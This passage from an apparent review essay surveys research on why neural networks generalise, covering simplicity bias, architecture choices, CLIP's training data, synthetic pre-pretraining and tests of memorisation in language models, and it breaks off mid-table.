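|---|---|
| Always "no" | 27.1% |
| Always "yes" | 27.1% |
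| *a* and *b*; its opposite | 2.1% each |
| Ten others, such as "*a*" or "*a* or *b*" | 4.2% each |
| Exactly one of *a* and *b*; its opposite | 0% |

The two constant functions fill more than half the space because they put few constraints on how the weights relate to each other. For example, the unit outputs "no" for every input whenever all three numbers are negative. For "*a* and *b*", *c* must be negative and outweigh each weight alone, but not the two together.

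In *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) sampled a larger network, with seven yes-or-no inputs and two hidden layers of 40 ReLU units each. Seven inputs allow 128 combinations, so there are 2¹²⁸ (about 3.4 × 10³⁸) possible functions. In up to ten billion draws, the frequencies of the functions closely followed a simple law, under which the most common function appears in about 1.1% of draws. The researchers estimated that the probabilities of different functions span 39 orders of magnitude.

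To measure complexity, they wrote out a function's 128 answers in a row and applied a standard compression method, which shortens lists that repeat themselves. All the frequent functions had low complexity. This fits a general upper limit on the probability of a function *f*:

$$P(f) \le 2^{-aK(f)+b}$$

Here *K*(*f*) estimates the Kolmogorov complexity of *f*, which is the length of the shortest program that produces its answers, and *a* and *b* are constants that depend on the map. A function with a long description therefore cannot fill much of the weight space, but one with a short description may not either. For example, the function that is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true has a short description, but no setting of the single unit produces it.

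Explaining generalisation requires the stronger statement that simple functions are common, because the network has to be likely to reach the true pattern. Valle Pérez and colleagues note that functions drawn at random typically have probabilities close to the limit. Some simple functions could still have probabilities far below it, and random draws would almost never find them. Their account also assumes that SGD picks almost evenly from the weight settings that fit the data. Peleg and Hein found a 13.5-point gap between SGD and random search, which contradicts this assumption for at least one small image task.

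### An inbuilt Occam's razor

In ReLU networks, the bias towards simple functions barely changes with the spread of the random weights, so researchers could not easily weaken it to see whether generalisation suffered. Mingard, Rees and colleagues weakened the bias in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2025) by using tanh, an activation function that levels off at −1 and 1. Their network had seven yes-or-no inputs and ten layers of 40 units, and they drew its weights from a bell curve with a spread *σ* between 1 and 8. When *σ* is large, such a network enters a chaotic regime, where small differences between inputs grow from layer to layer and similar inputs can produce unrelated outputs.

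They estimated the prior, meaning the probability of each function before training, from 100 million random draws. Then they trained networks on 64 of the 128 inputs until they made no errors, and tested them on the other 64. Picking one of the 2⁶⁴ functions that fit the training data, with equal probability, would give 50% test accuracy on average. Networks with *σ* = 1 generalised much better than networks with *σ* = 8 on simple targets, but both did badly on very complicated ones.

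The network with *σ* = 8 still had a huge bias towards simplicity. The researchers estimated that its simplest functions were about 10²⁵ times as likely as the average function. This bias was too weak to make the network favour simple functions overall, because the number of functions with complexity *K* grows roughly as 2ᴷ. If the probability of each one shrinks as 2⁻ᴷ, the two effects cancel, and a random network is about equally likely to have any level of complexity. That is roughly what they found at *σ* = 1. If the probability shrinks only as 2^(−0.9*K*), the functions of complexity 100 are together 256 times as likely as those of complexity 20, and the network usually fits the data with a needlessly complicated function.

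Mingard and colleagues also used the prior to predict what SGD would find. With *m* training examples, their approximation is

$$P(K \mid \text{data}) \propto P(K)\,(1-\varepsilon_K)^m$$

where *ε*ₖ is the error of the best functions of complexity *K*. The last factor is the chance that such a function fits the training data. Nothing in the formula describes SGD, yet it reproduced the main trends in the complexity of SGD's solutions across three targets, several training set sizes and both values of *σ*.

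This is good evidence that the prior matters, but it may understate what SGD adds. The researchers recorded each network when it first reached zero training error, whereas Peleg and Hein found that SGD kept improving networks after they fitted the data. The experiment also changed only the scale of the starting weights, which is a setting that people choose. The architecture in the usual sense, meaning the layers, connections and activation function, stayed the same.

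In the published *Peer Review File*, one referee called the seven-input setting "extremely unrealistic". Mingard and colleagues replied that the network could express all 2¹²⁸ functions and could easily overfit, and that calculations for infinitely wide networks gave very similar results. They also trained larger tanh networks on 1,000 MNIST images and 5,000 from CIFAR-10. A larger *σ* and more layers again made generalisation worse, but these networks were too big for them to compute the full prediction.

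Their explanation covers only why networks with so much capacity generalise at all. They say much of recent progress in models such as GPT-4 probably comes from biases that the optimiser adds, so their result does not rule out a large role for gradient descent in today's systems.

### Which components create the bias

In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Nicolicioiu and colleagues (2024) examined which parts of a network make its function simple when its weights are random. They evaluated random-weight networks on a grid of inputs and measured the complexity of the output in three ways, which largely agreed: how quickly it varied, the order of polynomial needed to approximate it, and how well it compressed.

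| Towards simple functions | No effect | Towards complicated functions |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU and similar activations | Width | Other activations, such as tanh and sine |
| Small weights | Size of the constants added in each layer | Large weights |
| Layer normalisation | | Depth |
| Residual connections | | Multiplying signals together |

Plain ReLU networks are an exception to the entries for depth and large weights, since their functions stayed simple even when the networks were deep or had large weights. Transformers combine components from both outer columns. Attention multiplies signals, which raises complexity, while layer normalisation (which rescales the signals within a layer) and residual connections lower it. An untrained GPT-2, an early language model, produced relatively simple, repetitive sequences, and replacing its activation function could make them more or less complex.

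Teney and colleagues also built a network with no preference between slow and fast variation, by fixing its first layer to a full set of sine waves. Gradient descent could train it, but it did not generalise, so they describe it as practically useless. Guess and check, which had worked for Chiang and colleagues with an ordinary network, also failed with this one. This is one of the clearest results in favour of Sutton's claim, because gradient descent did not supply the missing preference. Gradient descent may still help a better architecture generalise.

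The bias is therefore not a property of all networks. Fink (2026), in *Why AI works*, derives an exponential bias towards simple outputs from repeated logic operations in a fully connected system, which suggests that the bias needs no deliberate design. But engineers can remove it by changing a component, and they chose the components now in use. The standard explanation for the popularity of ReLU and residual connections is that they make deep networks easier to train. Teney and colleagues think these components are also popular because researchers collectively searched for architectures that work on real data, in which case researchers selected for simplicity without knowing it.

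### Tasks that need complicated functions

A bias towards simple functions does harm when the right answer changes abruptly or often. In one test in *Neural Redshift*, networks had to add whole numbers and predict a label that depended on the remainder after dividing the sum by 10, 7 or 4. With a smaller divisor, the label switches more often as the sum rises. ReLU networks fit the training data in all three versions but generalised only when the divisor was 10. Some networks with other activations, such as tanh and sine, learned all three versions after the researchers multiplied the inputs to each activation by a suitable constant. The remainder rule has a short program in every version, so the ReLU networks' failures also illustrate that a function with low Kolmogorov complexity is not always easy for a network to learn.

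*Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (Teney, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for learning a network's activation function. The method represents the function by its values at about 50 points. An inner loop trains a new network with the function fixed, and an outer loop uses gradient descent to adjust the function so that the trained networks do better on held-out data.

In image classification, the best learned activation functions barely improved on ReLU, and one closely resembled GELU, a smooth variant already in wide use. But when the network had to output the class as a number, learned activations gave clear improvements on the same images, and the more accurate networks computed more complicated functions. On 16 tabular datasets, ordinary networks generally did worse than decision trees, which split data at sharp thresholds, but learned activations closed that gap.

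The largest improvement came on 22 algorithmic tasks, including arithmetic. Average accuracy was 19.9% with ReLU, 54.0% with a separate activation learned for each task, and 61.5% with one learned on all the tasks together. On modular addition, networks with learned activations reached high accuracy about ten times sooner, although some lost accuracy when training continued.

This is close to the automated search for better generalisation that Sutton wants, and it runs on gradient descent. But the outer loop still needs suitable held-out data. Teney and colleagues used pictures that combined a digit with a CIFAR-10 photograph, much like Shah and colleagues' stacked pictures. A ReLU network relied on the digit and scored no better than chance when only the photograph was informative. When the activation was instead learned on held-out pictures in which only the photograph predicted the label,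 the network relied more on the photograph. However, the person who prepared those pictures had already decided which feature the network should use. Even with the learned activation, the network came to rely mainly on the digit after enough training.

### Why simplicity might suit real data

ReLU networks do well on so many tasks that their bias must suit much of the data people care about. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) argue in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* that this is because real problems share a great deal of structure. Most conceivable data have no such structure. Fewer than one in 1,000 strings of a given length can be shortened by more than ten bits, because there are too few short programs. Photographs, text and measurements usually compress far more than that. Real targets are therefore very unlike typical draws from the uniform distribution that the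 no-free-lunch theorems average over.

Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, connects this to a standard guarantee. If a network *h* can be described in *K* bits, then with probability at least 1 − *δ*,

$$\text{error on new cases} \le \text{training error} + \sqrt{\frac{K \ln 2 + \ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

for *n* independent training examples from the same source as the new cases. With 50,000 examples, a network that compresses to 8,000 bits has an error at most about 24 percentage points above its training error, with 95% confidence. At 800,000 bits, the formula guarantees nothing. Wilson cites a more refined bound that limited the CIFAR-10 error of a network with millions of weights to 16.6%.

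The guarantee holds because there are few short descriptions, so a function that has one is unlikely to fit a lot of data by luck. It applies to any description language chosen before seeing the data, even one that gives messy functions the short descriptions. The theorem therefore doesn't contradict Sterkenburg and colleagues' objection that simplicity in itself has no proven link to success.

Wilson's broader point is that a learner doesn't need to exclude complicated functions. He contrasts hard constraints with soft inductive biases, which favour some solutions but allow all of them. His example is a polynomial of high degree with a penalty that grows with the power of *x*:

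$$\text{loss} = \text{misfit to the data} + \sum_j \gamma^j w_j^2, \qquad \gamma > 1$$

With *γ* = 2, a coefficient of 1 adds 2 to the penalty if it is on *x* but 1,024 if it is on *x*¹⁰. The model therefore fits a curve only when a straight line is not enough. In Wilson's tests on three problems, a penalised degree-15 polynomial did at least as well as both a quadratic and an unpenalised degree-15 polynomial, whatever the amount of data.

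Wilson also says that generalisation does not need the optimiser's bias. He bases this partly on Chiang and colleagues' guess-and-check experiments. Peleg and Hein's retest weakens that part of his case, but the rest does not depend on it.

### Convolution

Convolution is an example of a structure that people designed for a particular kind of data. A CIFAR-10 photograph contains 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers. A fully connected layer that turns it into a single 32 × 32 map of some feature needs 3,072 × 1,024 weights, or about 3.1 million. A convolutional layer can produce a map of the same size by applying one 3 × 3 × 3 filter, with 27 weights, at every position. Each unit therefore depends only on a small neighbourhood of pixels, and shifting the picture shifts the map by the same amount, a property called translation equivariance.

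The fully connected layer can also represent any such convolution, with most weights at zero and the rest shared, but it has to learn this from examples. If the training images show frogs only in the top left corner, nothing in the layer's architecture makes it treat a frog in the bottom right the same way. This probably helps explain why Inception did so much better than the MLP in Zhang and colleagues' experiment.

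A convolutional network's advantage over a fully connected one depends on how well its design matches the data. If someone rearranged the pixels of every photograph in the same random way, the convolutional network would lose most of its advantage. The fully connected network would on average learn as well as before, because its architecture does not depend on which pixels are neighbours.

More data should reduce the need for such constraints, because a network can learn from examples what the designer would otherwise have built in. Wilson describes experiments with residual pathway priors, which encourage a symmetry without enforcing it. On molecules, whose properties don't change when they rotate, a network with a soft preference for this symmetry did as well as one with the symmetry built in, and needed very little data to learn the symmetry almost perfectly. When the data had only an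 approximate symmetry, or none, the network with the soft preference did significantly better.

He also cites a finding that vision transformers, whose architecture does not enforce translation equivariance, can be more equivariant after training than convolutional networks, where the steps that reduce an image's resolution slightly break the symmetry. So a more generic architecture can learn a property that people once built in by hand. Human choices still matter, since standard training recipes often include randomly shifted copies of the images, from which the network learns the same property.

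### Limiting what a model can see

A designer can restrict which text a language model reads at each step. In *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of solving problems in several steps. In standard chain-of-thought reasoning, the model writes all its working in one sequence and can look back at all of it. A recursive model solves each subproblem in a fresh context and returns only the answer.

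Suppose the problem is to double 2, square the result and add 1, keeping only the last digit at each step. The recursive model opens a context for the squaring step, which opens another for the doubling. The inner context returns 4, the outer one returns 6, and the main context adds 1 to get 7. A chain-of-thought model writes the same steps, but all its earlier work stays visible.

Yang and colleagues prove that seeing more text is only a small disadvantage for a chain-of-thought model when new problems come from the same source as the training problems. With only a modest increase in size, the model can identify the text the recursive model would have seen and ignore the rest. More generally, if a broad class contains a million times as many rules as a specialised one, picking out a rule takes only about 20 more bits of information.

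Using all the text can do harm when conditions change, because it may make a wrong rule simpler than the right one. If an intermediate value always equals the final answer in training, copying that value is simpler than calculating the answer. Yang and colleagues prove that if the shortest rule using all the text is shorter than any rule using only the relevant part, it must fail on some subproblem from the training data when that subproblem appears alone.

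They tested this by training the same six-layer Transformer both ways on the same arithmetic problems, which needed at most 595 tokens of working.

| Length of working, relative to the limit | Recursive | Chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 1 times | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| 1 to 1.25 times | 99.3% | 79.0% |
| 1.25 to 1.5 times | 99.3% | 24.5% |
| 1.5 to 2 times | 99.6% | 14.2% |
| 3 to 5 times | 92.4% | 10.1% |
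| More than 5 times | 76.4% | 9.7% |

The chain-of-thought model's accuracy fell to about the level of guessing among ten possible last digits. These figures do not show that it had learned a shortcut, because it had to process sequences longer than any in its training data, while most of the recursive model's contexts stayed within the familiar range. In the last row, where those contexts also became longer, the recursive model's accuracy dropped too.

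A second experiment tested whether the models relied on shortcuts. The researchers built six sets of problems in which some feature of the full working, such as an intermediate value, indicated the correct answer during training but not in the test. The chain-of-thought model scored at least 99.7% on new problems where the feature still indicated the correct answer. On problems where it did not, the model scored between 0.3% and 14.7% and gave the answer predicted by the shortcut in 69.7% to 99.3% of cases. The recursive model, which had no access to the feature, scored between 86.0% and 99.7%.

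Both models could represent the right rule and learned from the same runs by gradient-based training. The results therefore fit Sutton's view that people bring about good generalisation, in this case by deciding what to hide. The more general learner did worse once conditions changed, which Yang and colleagues present as a limit to the argument for general methods in Sutton's own *The Bitter Lesson*.

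Recursion suits many problems, but in this experiment the researchers also generated the problems and marked where each subproblem began and ended. On ordinary tasks, someone or something has to make those divisions. If the context for a subproblem leaves out a necessary fact, the recursive model cannot look back to find it.

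## Changing the training data

Engineers can also leave the network and the training rule alone and change the examples. The best-studied case is CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021 after training it on 400 million web images and the text that came with them. CLIP has two parts, one network that turns an image into a list of numbers and another that does the same for text. Training makes the two lists similar when the image and text belong together, and dissimilar when they don't. In a batch of *N* pairs, with *s*ᵢⱼ for the similarity between image *i* and text *j*, the loss for the images is

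$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j} e^{s_{ij}/\tau}}$$

where *τ* sets how strongly close rivals count. A matching term covers the texts, and the whole is called a contrastive loss. To classify a photograph, CLIP compares it with texts such as "a photo of a dog" and "a photo of a cat" and picks the closest, so a user can name new classes without training the model again.

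In early tests, CLIP's accuracy fell by only 6 percentage points between ImageNet and ImageNetV2, a newly collected version of the ImageNet test, while classifiers trained on ImageNet typically lost 12. It was unclear why CLIP lost less. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) noted in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* that no change of algorithm had improved robustness on ImageNetV2 in several years of intensive research.

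### Five possible causes

CLIP differed from the older classifiers in the size of its training set, the source of its images, its training on language, its use of text prompts at test time and its contrastive loss. Fang and colleagues examined these one at a time. Models with higher ImageNet scores usually do better on other image tests too, so they measured effective robustness, which corrects for this:

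$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_{\text{shifted}}(f) - \beta\big(\text{acc}_{\text{ImageNet}}(f)\big)$$

Here *β* gives the score on the shifted test that ImageNet-trained models usually reach at the same ImageNet accuracy.

Earlier work had ruled out dataset size, because training on a random subset of the same images lowers accuracy but leaves effective robustness unchanged. To isolate the effect of language, Fang and colleagues recovered the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags of 463,622 ImageNet training images. They trained some models on the images and texts with CLIP's method, and others on the same images with ordinary class labels. Both kinds of model followed roughly the same trend, and neither came close to the robustness of OpenAI's CLIP. Starting from the text network that OpenAI had trained on all 400 million pairs raised accuracy but not effective robustness.

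The researchers also tried to get the robustness without the language. CLIP training on 15 million captioned Flickr photographs produces robust models. They trained a network on the same images without their captions, then taught it the ImageNet classes with 1.7 million photographs whose captions contained exactly one class name. It scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% across the shifted tests, compared with 37.9% and 19.9% for CLIP. Over a hundred variations of the test prompts gave no more robustness than mixing in random guesses would. Other contrastive methods, when trained on ImageNet, gave little or no robustness.

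The remaining explanation was the source of the images. Language still helped indirectly, because captions let engineers train on varied web images without paying anyone to sort them into classes.

### Near-copies and whole styles

A varied training set might help simply because it contains near-copies of the test images. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) checked this in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, using LAION-400M, a public collection of captioned web images. LAION-400M contained near-copies of 3.1% of the pictures in ImageNet-Sketch, a test set of black-and-white sketches, while ImageNet's training set contained near-copies of only 0.04%. CLIP correctly classified up to 69% of the sketches that had near-copies in the web data, but only 35% of those with no close counterpart.

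For each test sketch, they then removed every web image that resembled it more than the closest ImageNet training image did. This eliminated 8.3 million of about 201 million images. After retraining, CLIP's accuracy on the sketches fell only from 50.2% to 44.8%. An ImageNet-trained model with the same ImageNet accuracy would score about 14%, so CLIP kept an advantage of about 30 points.

But removing near-copies of a sketched dog leaves sketches of cats in the training set. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, call this domain contamination, meaning that the training data contain the same kind of material as the test, even without copies of test items. They labelled 19,000 random web images by hand as natural images, renditions (such as drawings and paintings) or ambiguous, and used most of them to train classifiers that sorted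 about 200 million more. Between 7.9% and 13.9% of the web images were renditions, depending on how certain the classifier had to be, compared with 0.4% to 1.2% of ImageNet. After near-copies of images from six tests were removed, at least 6.4% of the remaining web images were still renditions.

With the stricter setting, they collected 57 million natural images and 16 million renditions. They then trained the same CLIP architecture from scratch on several sets of 57 million images each.

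| Training images | Accuracy on natural images | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural only | 36.9% | 22.0% |
| 41 million natural, 16 million renditions | 36.9% | 41.5% |
| Random web sample | 37.6% | 40.7% |

Removing renditions from the training data nearly halved accuracy on renditions but hardly changed accuracy on natural images, so the natural-only set was not just worse data. The standard rendition tests contain some ordinary photographs, and the gap widened when the researchers removed them, with accuracy at 17.8% for the natural-only set and 39.6% for the random sample. The relative loss was about the same for training sets of 4 million and 57 million images. In a related result, *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) reports that after further training on ImageNet, CLIP did worse on datasets that differed more from ImageNet.

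Mayilvahanan and colleagues conclude that training on web-scale data only creates an illusion of out-of-distribution generalisation. Extending that conclusion to every kind of transfer would be an overstatement, because a network that recognises a sketch of a dog after training on photographs of dogs and sketches of cats has still combined two things it learned separately.

The random web sample also did about as well as the set with 16 million renditions, although it probably contained only 5 to 8 million clear renditions.

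### How much transfers between styles

Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025), in *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, measured this kind of transfer by controlling which styles and objects CLIP was trained on. Their images showed 345 kinds of object as photographs, sketches, clip art, paintings, infographics and quick doodles. They tested each model on 15 kinds, including lions, pizzas and saxophones, in one style at a time, with all 345 names as possible answers. For each tested style, they kept the total number of training images similar across the training mixtures.

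On the sketches, accuracy was 19.5% after training on natural images, 30.1% after adding every style except sketches, and 44.3% when training also included sketches of the tested objects. The share of the total gain that came without any sketches was therefore

$$\frac{30.1 - 19.5}{44.3 - 19.5} = \frac{10.6}{24.8} \approx 43\%$$

The same calculation gives very different results for other styles.

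| Tested style | Natural images only | Other styles added | Tested style and objects included | Share of gain without the tested style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sketches | 19.5% | 30.1% | 44.3% | 43% |
| Clip art | 20.3% | 27.4% | 36.6% | 44% |
| Infographics | 11.8% | 13.6% | 18.8% | 26% |
| Doodles | 0.8% | 4.8% | 51.5% | 8% |
| Paintings | 34.1% | 33.8% | 41.8% | None |

The 43% also depends on the choice of ceiling. A model trained only on natural images and sketches reached 50.3% on the tested sketches, probably because its fixed quota of images included more sketches. Using that result as the ceiling lowers the share to 34%.

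Adding styles to the training data helps most when they resemble the tested style. Clip art and paintings raised the score on sketches the most, while infographics and doodles did little or slightly lowered it. The other styles did not improve the score on paintings, possibly because paintings often contain as much detail as photographs.

A network can fail to connect one style with the others, as happened with doodles. A model trained on doodles of 330 objects recognised 50.7% of doodles of those objects, but only 1.7% of doodles of another 15 that it had seen only in photographs and other styles. Kempf and colleagues traced which units mattered most for each class and found that doodles shared fewer of them with other styles. They suggest that the network had learned to process doodles separately, so what it learned from them didn't help it recognise doodles of the other 15 objects.

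### Why partial exposure can hurt

When Kempf and colleagues added sketches of the 330 untested objects to the varied mixture, accuracy on the 15 tested objects fell from 30.1% to 28.1%, even though sketches of some objects would be expected to help with sketches of others. The 2-point drop is somewhat larger than the variation between runs, which was 1.4 points without the added sketches and 0.8 points with them.

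A shortcut could explain this. Every sketch in training showed one of the 330 objects, but no sketch in the test did. A model that has learned the rule that any sketch shows one of those objects will tend to call a sketched lion a tiger, for example, because it has seen sketches of tigers but none of lions.

To test the explanation, the researchers replaced those sketches with sketches of objects that were not among the 345 possible answers. Accuracy rose to 36.9%, 70% of the way from the natural-only score to the ceiling of 44.3%. When natural images were the only other training data, the same replacement raised accuracy from 19.2% to 27.1%. Part of this improvement may come from the test itself, since a model can't wrongly answer "tiger" if "tiger" is not an option. The shortcut could still exist and cause errors if someone added those names to the list.

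This also helps to explain why removing near-copies had lowered CLIP's performance so little. The web data still contained sketches of a huge range of other things, many of them outside the test classes, and Kempf and colleagues suggest that CLIP combined what it learned from these sketches with what it learned from photographs.

### Teaching a network to recombine

Nobody assembled the web images to teach that skill, but people can design data to teach a chosen skill. Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni did so in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (2023), responding to an old criticism that neural networks do not reliably combine familiar parts in new ways. A person who learns a new verb, "to dax", immediately understands "dax twice", but networks with ordinary training often fail on such combinations.

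Meta-learning for compositionality trains a standard Transformer on a long series of small puzzles. One puzzle might include examples showing that "dax" means a red circle, "wif" means a green circle and "dax fep" means three red circles. The network then has to give the meaning of "wif fep". The next puzzle uses the same words with different meanings, so memorising what "dax" means doesn't help. To do well across the puzzles, the network has to work out the meanings from each puzzle's examples and combine them. Gradient descent changes the weights during this training, but they stay fixed when the network solves a new puzzle. In MAML, by contrast, adapting to a new task takes another step of gradient descent.

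On three tests of new combinations from SCAN, a benchmark that pairs simple commands with sequences of actions, the network made errors in at most 0.22% of cases. The same architecture with ordinary training had error rates at least seven times as high across the benchmarks. But the new method failed every time the answers had to be longer than any in training, and it also failed on sentences with unfamiliar, more complex structures. The network had learned little beyond the kind of recombination that the puzzles required.

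### Training on brackets before language

Some researchers train a language model on meaningless symbols before it sees any language. Papadimitriou and Jurafsky (2023), in *Injecting structural hints*, treat this as a way to choose the model's inductive bias. They train a model on sequences that follow one structural principle, then measure how well it learns English, Japanese or Basque from limited text.

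In *Between Circuits and Chomsky*, Hu, Petty and colleagues (2025) had the most success with *k*-Shuffle Dyck, an artificial language in which every opening bracket must eventually close but brackets of different types may cross, as in ( [ ) ]. A model with 1 billion parameters that started with about 30 million tokens of brackets needed 1.10 billion tokens in total to reach the loss that a model without this first stage reached after 1.63 billion, or 33% fewer. The structure of the brackets mattered, because starting with random strings was worse than skipping the first stage. Imitations that matched the frequencies of single brackets, pairs and triples but didn't follow the closing rule also did worse than the real language.

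The saving has been hard to reproduce reliably. In *Instability of LLM Pre-Pretraining*, Riazhskykh, Luu and Bojar (2026) tried four bracket languages, two ways of splitting text into tokens and six European languages, running each combination with three random seeds. Of the 48 combinations for their smallest models, 20 gave a gain with every seed, 6 gave a loss with every seed and 22 gave mixed results. English had the best results, with consistent gains in seven of its eight combinations, compared with 13 of 40 for the other five languages combined.

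Starting weights can distort this comparison, as they did in the early tests of guess and check. *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata* (2026) reported that training first on grids of cells that a randomly chosen rule updates step by step helped more than training first on natural text. Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Pre-pretraining*, reproduced a 5.4% improvement in perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next token. When they reduced the spread of the starting values for the token representations from 1 to 0.02, both models improved, but the one that hadn't trained on the grids improved more, which closed the gap.

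Stern and colleagues also tested whether training on synthetic data is a good use of computing time. When the synthetic stage shared a fixed computing budget with natural text, it never gave better text prediction than using the whole budget for text, even if that meant repeating the same 100 million tokens. When the synthetic stage was added on top of the budget, it helped models trained on 50 or 100 million tokens of text, but the benefit had disappeared by 1 billion. The models also forgot the synthetic task once language training began, which is the interference Sutton complains about. Mixing in synthetic data throughout training prevented the forgetting but did not significantly improve the models' language skills.

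Larger experiments by Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*, were more favourable. In models with 3 billion parameters, 500 steps of bracket training raised the average score on ten benchmarks by 1.3 points, while 500 extra steps on ordinary text raised it by 0.2. In a longer run, a model that started with brackets scored 62.3 after 63 billion tokens, while a model that started without them scored 62.0 after 84 billion. The average gain at 7 billion parameters was 0.6 points. Most of these comparisons used one run per setup, and the researchers did not vary the scale of the starting weights. Stern and colleagues found no such advantage in a model with 881 million parameters trained on 50 billion tokens, so it would be worth repeating the larger experiments with the starting weights from that study.

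The two groups that found benefits also disagree about what models learn from the brackets. Hu and colleagues attributed the gain partly to sensitivity to grammatical structure. Yamaguchi and colleagues found no stable improvement in grammar in 11 of 12 combinations of model size and text, but recall of a list from earlier in the text improved in all 12. Matching a bracket requires finding a particular earlier symbol, which may be the useful skill. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) reports lasting benefits from data generated by simple algorithms, but the effect depends heavily on the algorithm. When Yamaguchi and colleagues had models delete repeated symbols, which only requires keeping track of what has appeared, the average score fell by 7.2 points.

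### Data, designers and the algorithm

Better data produce generalisation only if the learner can use them. A program that stored every painting and piece of clip art and looked for exact matches would do no better on sketches. The gain also depends on the network's design. In single runs by Kempf and colleagues, adding other styles to the training data raised accuracy on unseen sketches from 19.6% to 31.8% with a convolutional image network, but only from 11.3% to 15.2% and from 5.9% to 8.2% with two Transformers. They also found that CLIP consistently did better than ordinary classifiers trained on similar mixtures, possibly because of its richer captions, so Fang and colleagues may have dismissed the role of language too soon.

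Human design contributed most in Lake and Baroni's work. They changed the meanings of the words from puzzle to puzzle so that memorising them would fail. If that leaves only one workable way to fit the training puzzles, then by Sutton's own standard finding it is not generalisation, and the credit belongs to the people who wrote the puzzles. The network trained on mixed image styles could have fitted each style separately, as it apparently did for doodles, but it shared enough processing between clip art, paintings and photographs to help with sketches. That is better evidence of a useful inductive bias in the learner, although these experiments can't show how much of it comes from gradient descent and how much from the architecture.

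In *What Survives the Reset*, Fittschen, Messner and colleagues (2026) trained 127-million-parameter models on English, German or Turkish. They then reset everything tied to the vocabulary and trained the models on English with a new vocabulary. After 10 million words, the best model from each starting language had lower perplexity than models that started from random weights, by 45% for English, 35% for German and 37% for Turkish. German and Turkish gave most of the improvement that English did, so most of the benefit could not have come from knowledge of English.

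The researchers traced it to an induction circuit, which completes repeated patterns. After "a b c a b", it predicts "c". One part of the network marks each position with the token before it, so "c" is marked as preceded by "b". When "b" appears again, a later part finds the position with that mark and copies the "c". Transplanting the first layer and six attention heads into an otherwise random model recovered 79% of the benefit after 30 million words. Replacing those parts with random weights in the trained model left 6% of the benefit.

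Fittschen and colleagues then wrote the circuit by hand into a randomly initialised model, using a few measurements from the trained one but none of its weights. After 30 million words, its perplexity was 70.5, compared with 70.9 for the model with the full first stage and 88.4 for one that started from scratch. The advantage was temporary, because models that start from scratch form their own induction heads after about 15 to 30 million words. The researchers supplied a circuit that the model would otherwise have learned from data, but they knew what to build because earlier researchers had found such circuits in networks trained by gradient descent.

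## Checking what a language model had already seen

Fittschen and colleagues trained their models themselves, so they knew everything in the training data. The companies that build the largest language models seldom publish their training data, so outsiders can't tell whether it contained a given test question. When Patel began to ask about an entirely new problem, Sutton replied that the models were perhaps getting "a bunch of things right" and that the question was why. He called the models "not a good way to do science" because so much about them is uncontrolled.

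A model might answer a question correctly because it memorised the answer, learned a method from many similar questions, or combined skills that appeared only separately in its training data. Researchers have tried to tell these apart by searching the training data, altering the questions, and training small models on data they generated themselves.

### Searching and tracing the training data

When the training data are public, anyone can search them for the test questions. A match means that the model could have memorised the answer. If there is no match, the model may still have seen the question, because a search for exact wording misses translations, paraphrases and copies with different names. It also misses material of the same kind as the test questions, like the sketches in CLIP's training data.

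Even a simple search is hard at this scale, because most search methods need a massive index of the data. In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) used OLMo2, whose training data is public, but still could not be sure whether it had seen their tests. They used two indirect methods to look for signs of memorisation in the models' behaviour. The results were inconclusive in most cases, but suggested that the models had not memorised the tests outright.

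Ruis and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, traced answers back to documents instead. Pretraining is a language model's initial training on a large body of text. For two models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters, they took a sample of 2.5 billion tokens from the pretraining data. They then estimated how the log-probability of an answer *a* would change if a document *d* had counted slightly more in training:

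$$\nabla \log p(a)^{\top} \, H^{-1} \, \nabla \log p(d)$$

*H* describes the curvature of the training loss around the final weights. Apart from *H*, this is the same overlap between gradients that makes training on one example help or harm performance on another.

For factual questions, the answer often appeared in the most influential documents, and these were mostly different for each question. For simple mathematical problems, the answer usually did not appear in the most influential documents, and the same documents tended to influence the model's answers to many problems of one type. Many of those documents demonstrated the method in formulas or code. This is good evidence against plain memorisation, although the answers could have been in data outside the sample. The evidence would not satisfy Sutton if only one method solves every problem of a type.

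### Changing the rules of a problem

Altering a question can also check for memorisation in models whose training data are secret. Researchers often change the numbers, which rules out a memorised answer. But Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025) point out in *OMEGA* that new numbers often leave the steps of the solution unchanged, so a memorised method still works.

In *The Paradox of Outcome Optimization*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had a model rewrite 472 problems from MATH, a standard benchmark, to include an explicit new rule, such as doing addition before multiplication. Under that rule, 2 + 3 × 4 is 20, not 14. They compared models rewarded during training only for the final answer with models rewarded for each step.

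| Model | Rewards | Standard problems | Altered problems | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion parameters | Final answer | 68.0% | 38.1% | 29.9 |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion parameters | Each step | 69.9% | 58.7% | 11.2 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | Final answer | 79.2% | 43.6% | 35.6 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | Each step | 81.1% | 73.4% | 7.7 |
| Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | Final answer | 46.4% | 22.0% | 24.4 |
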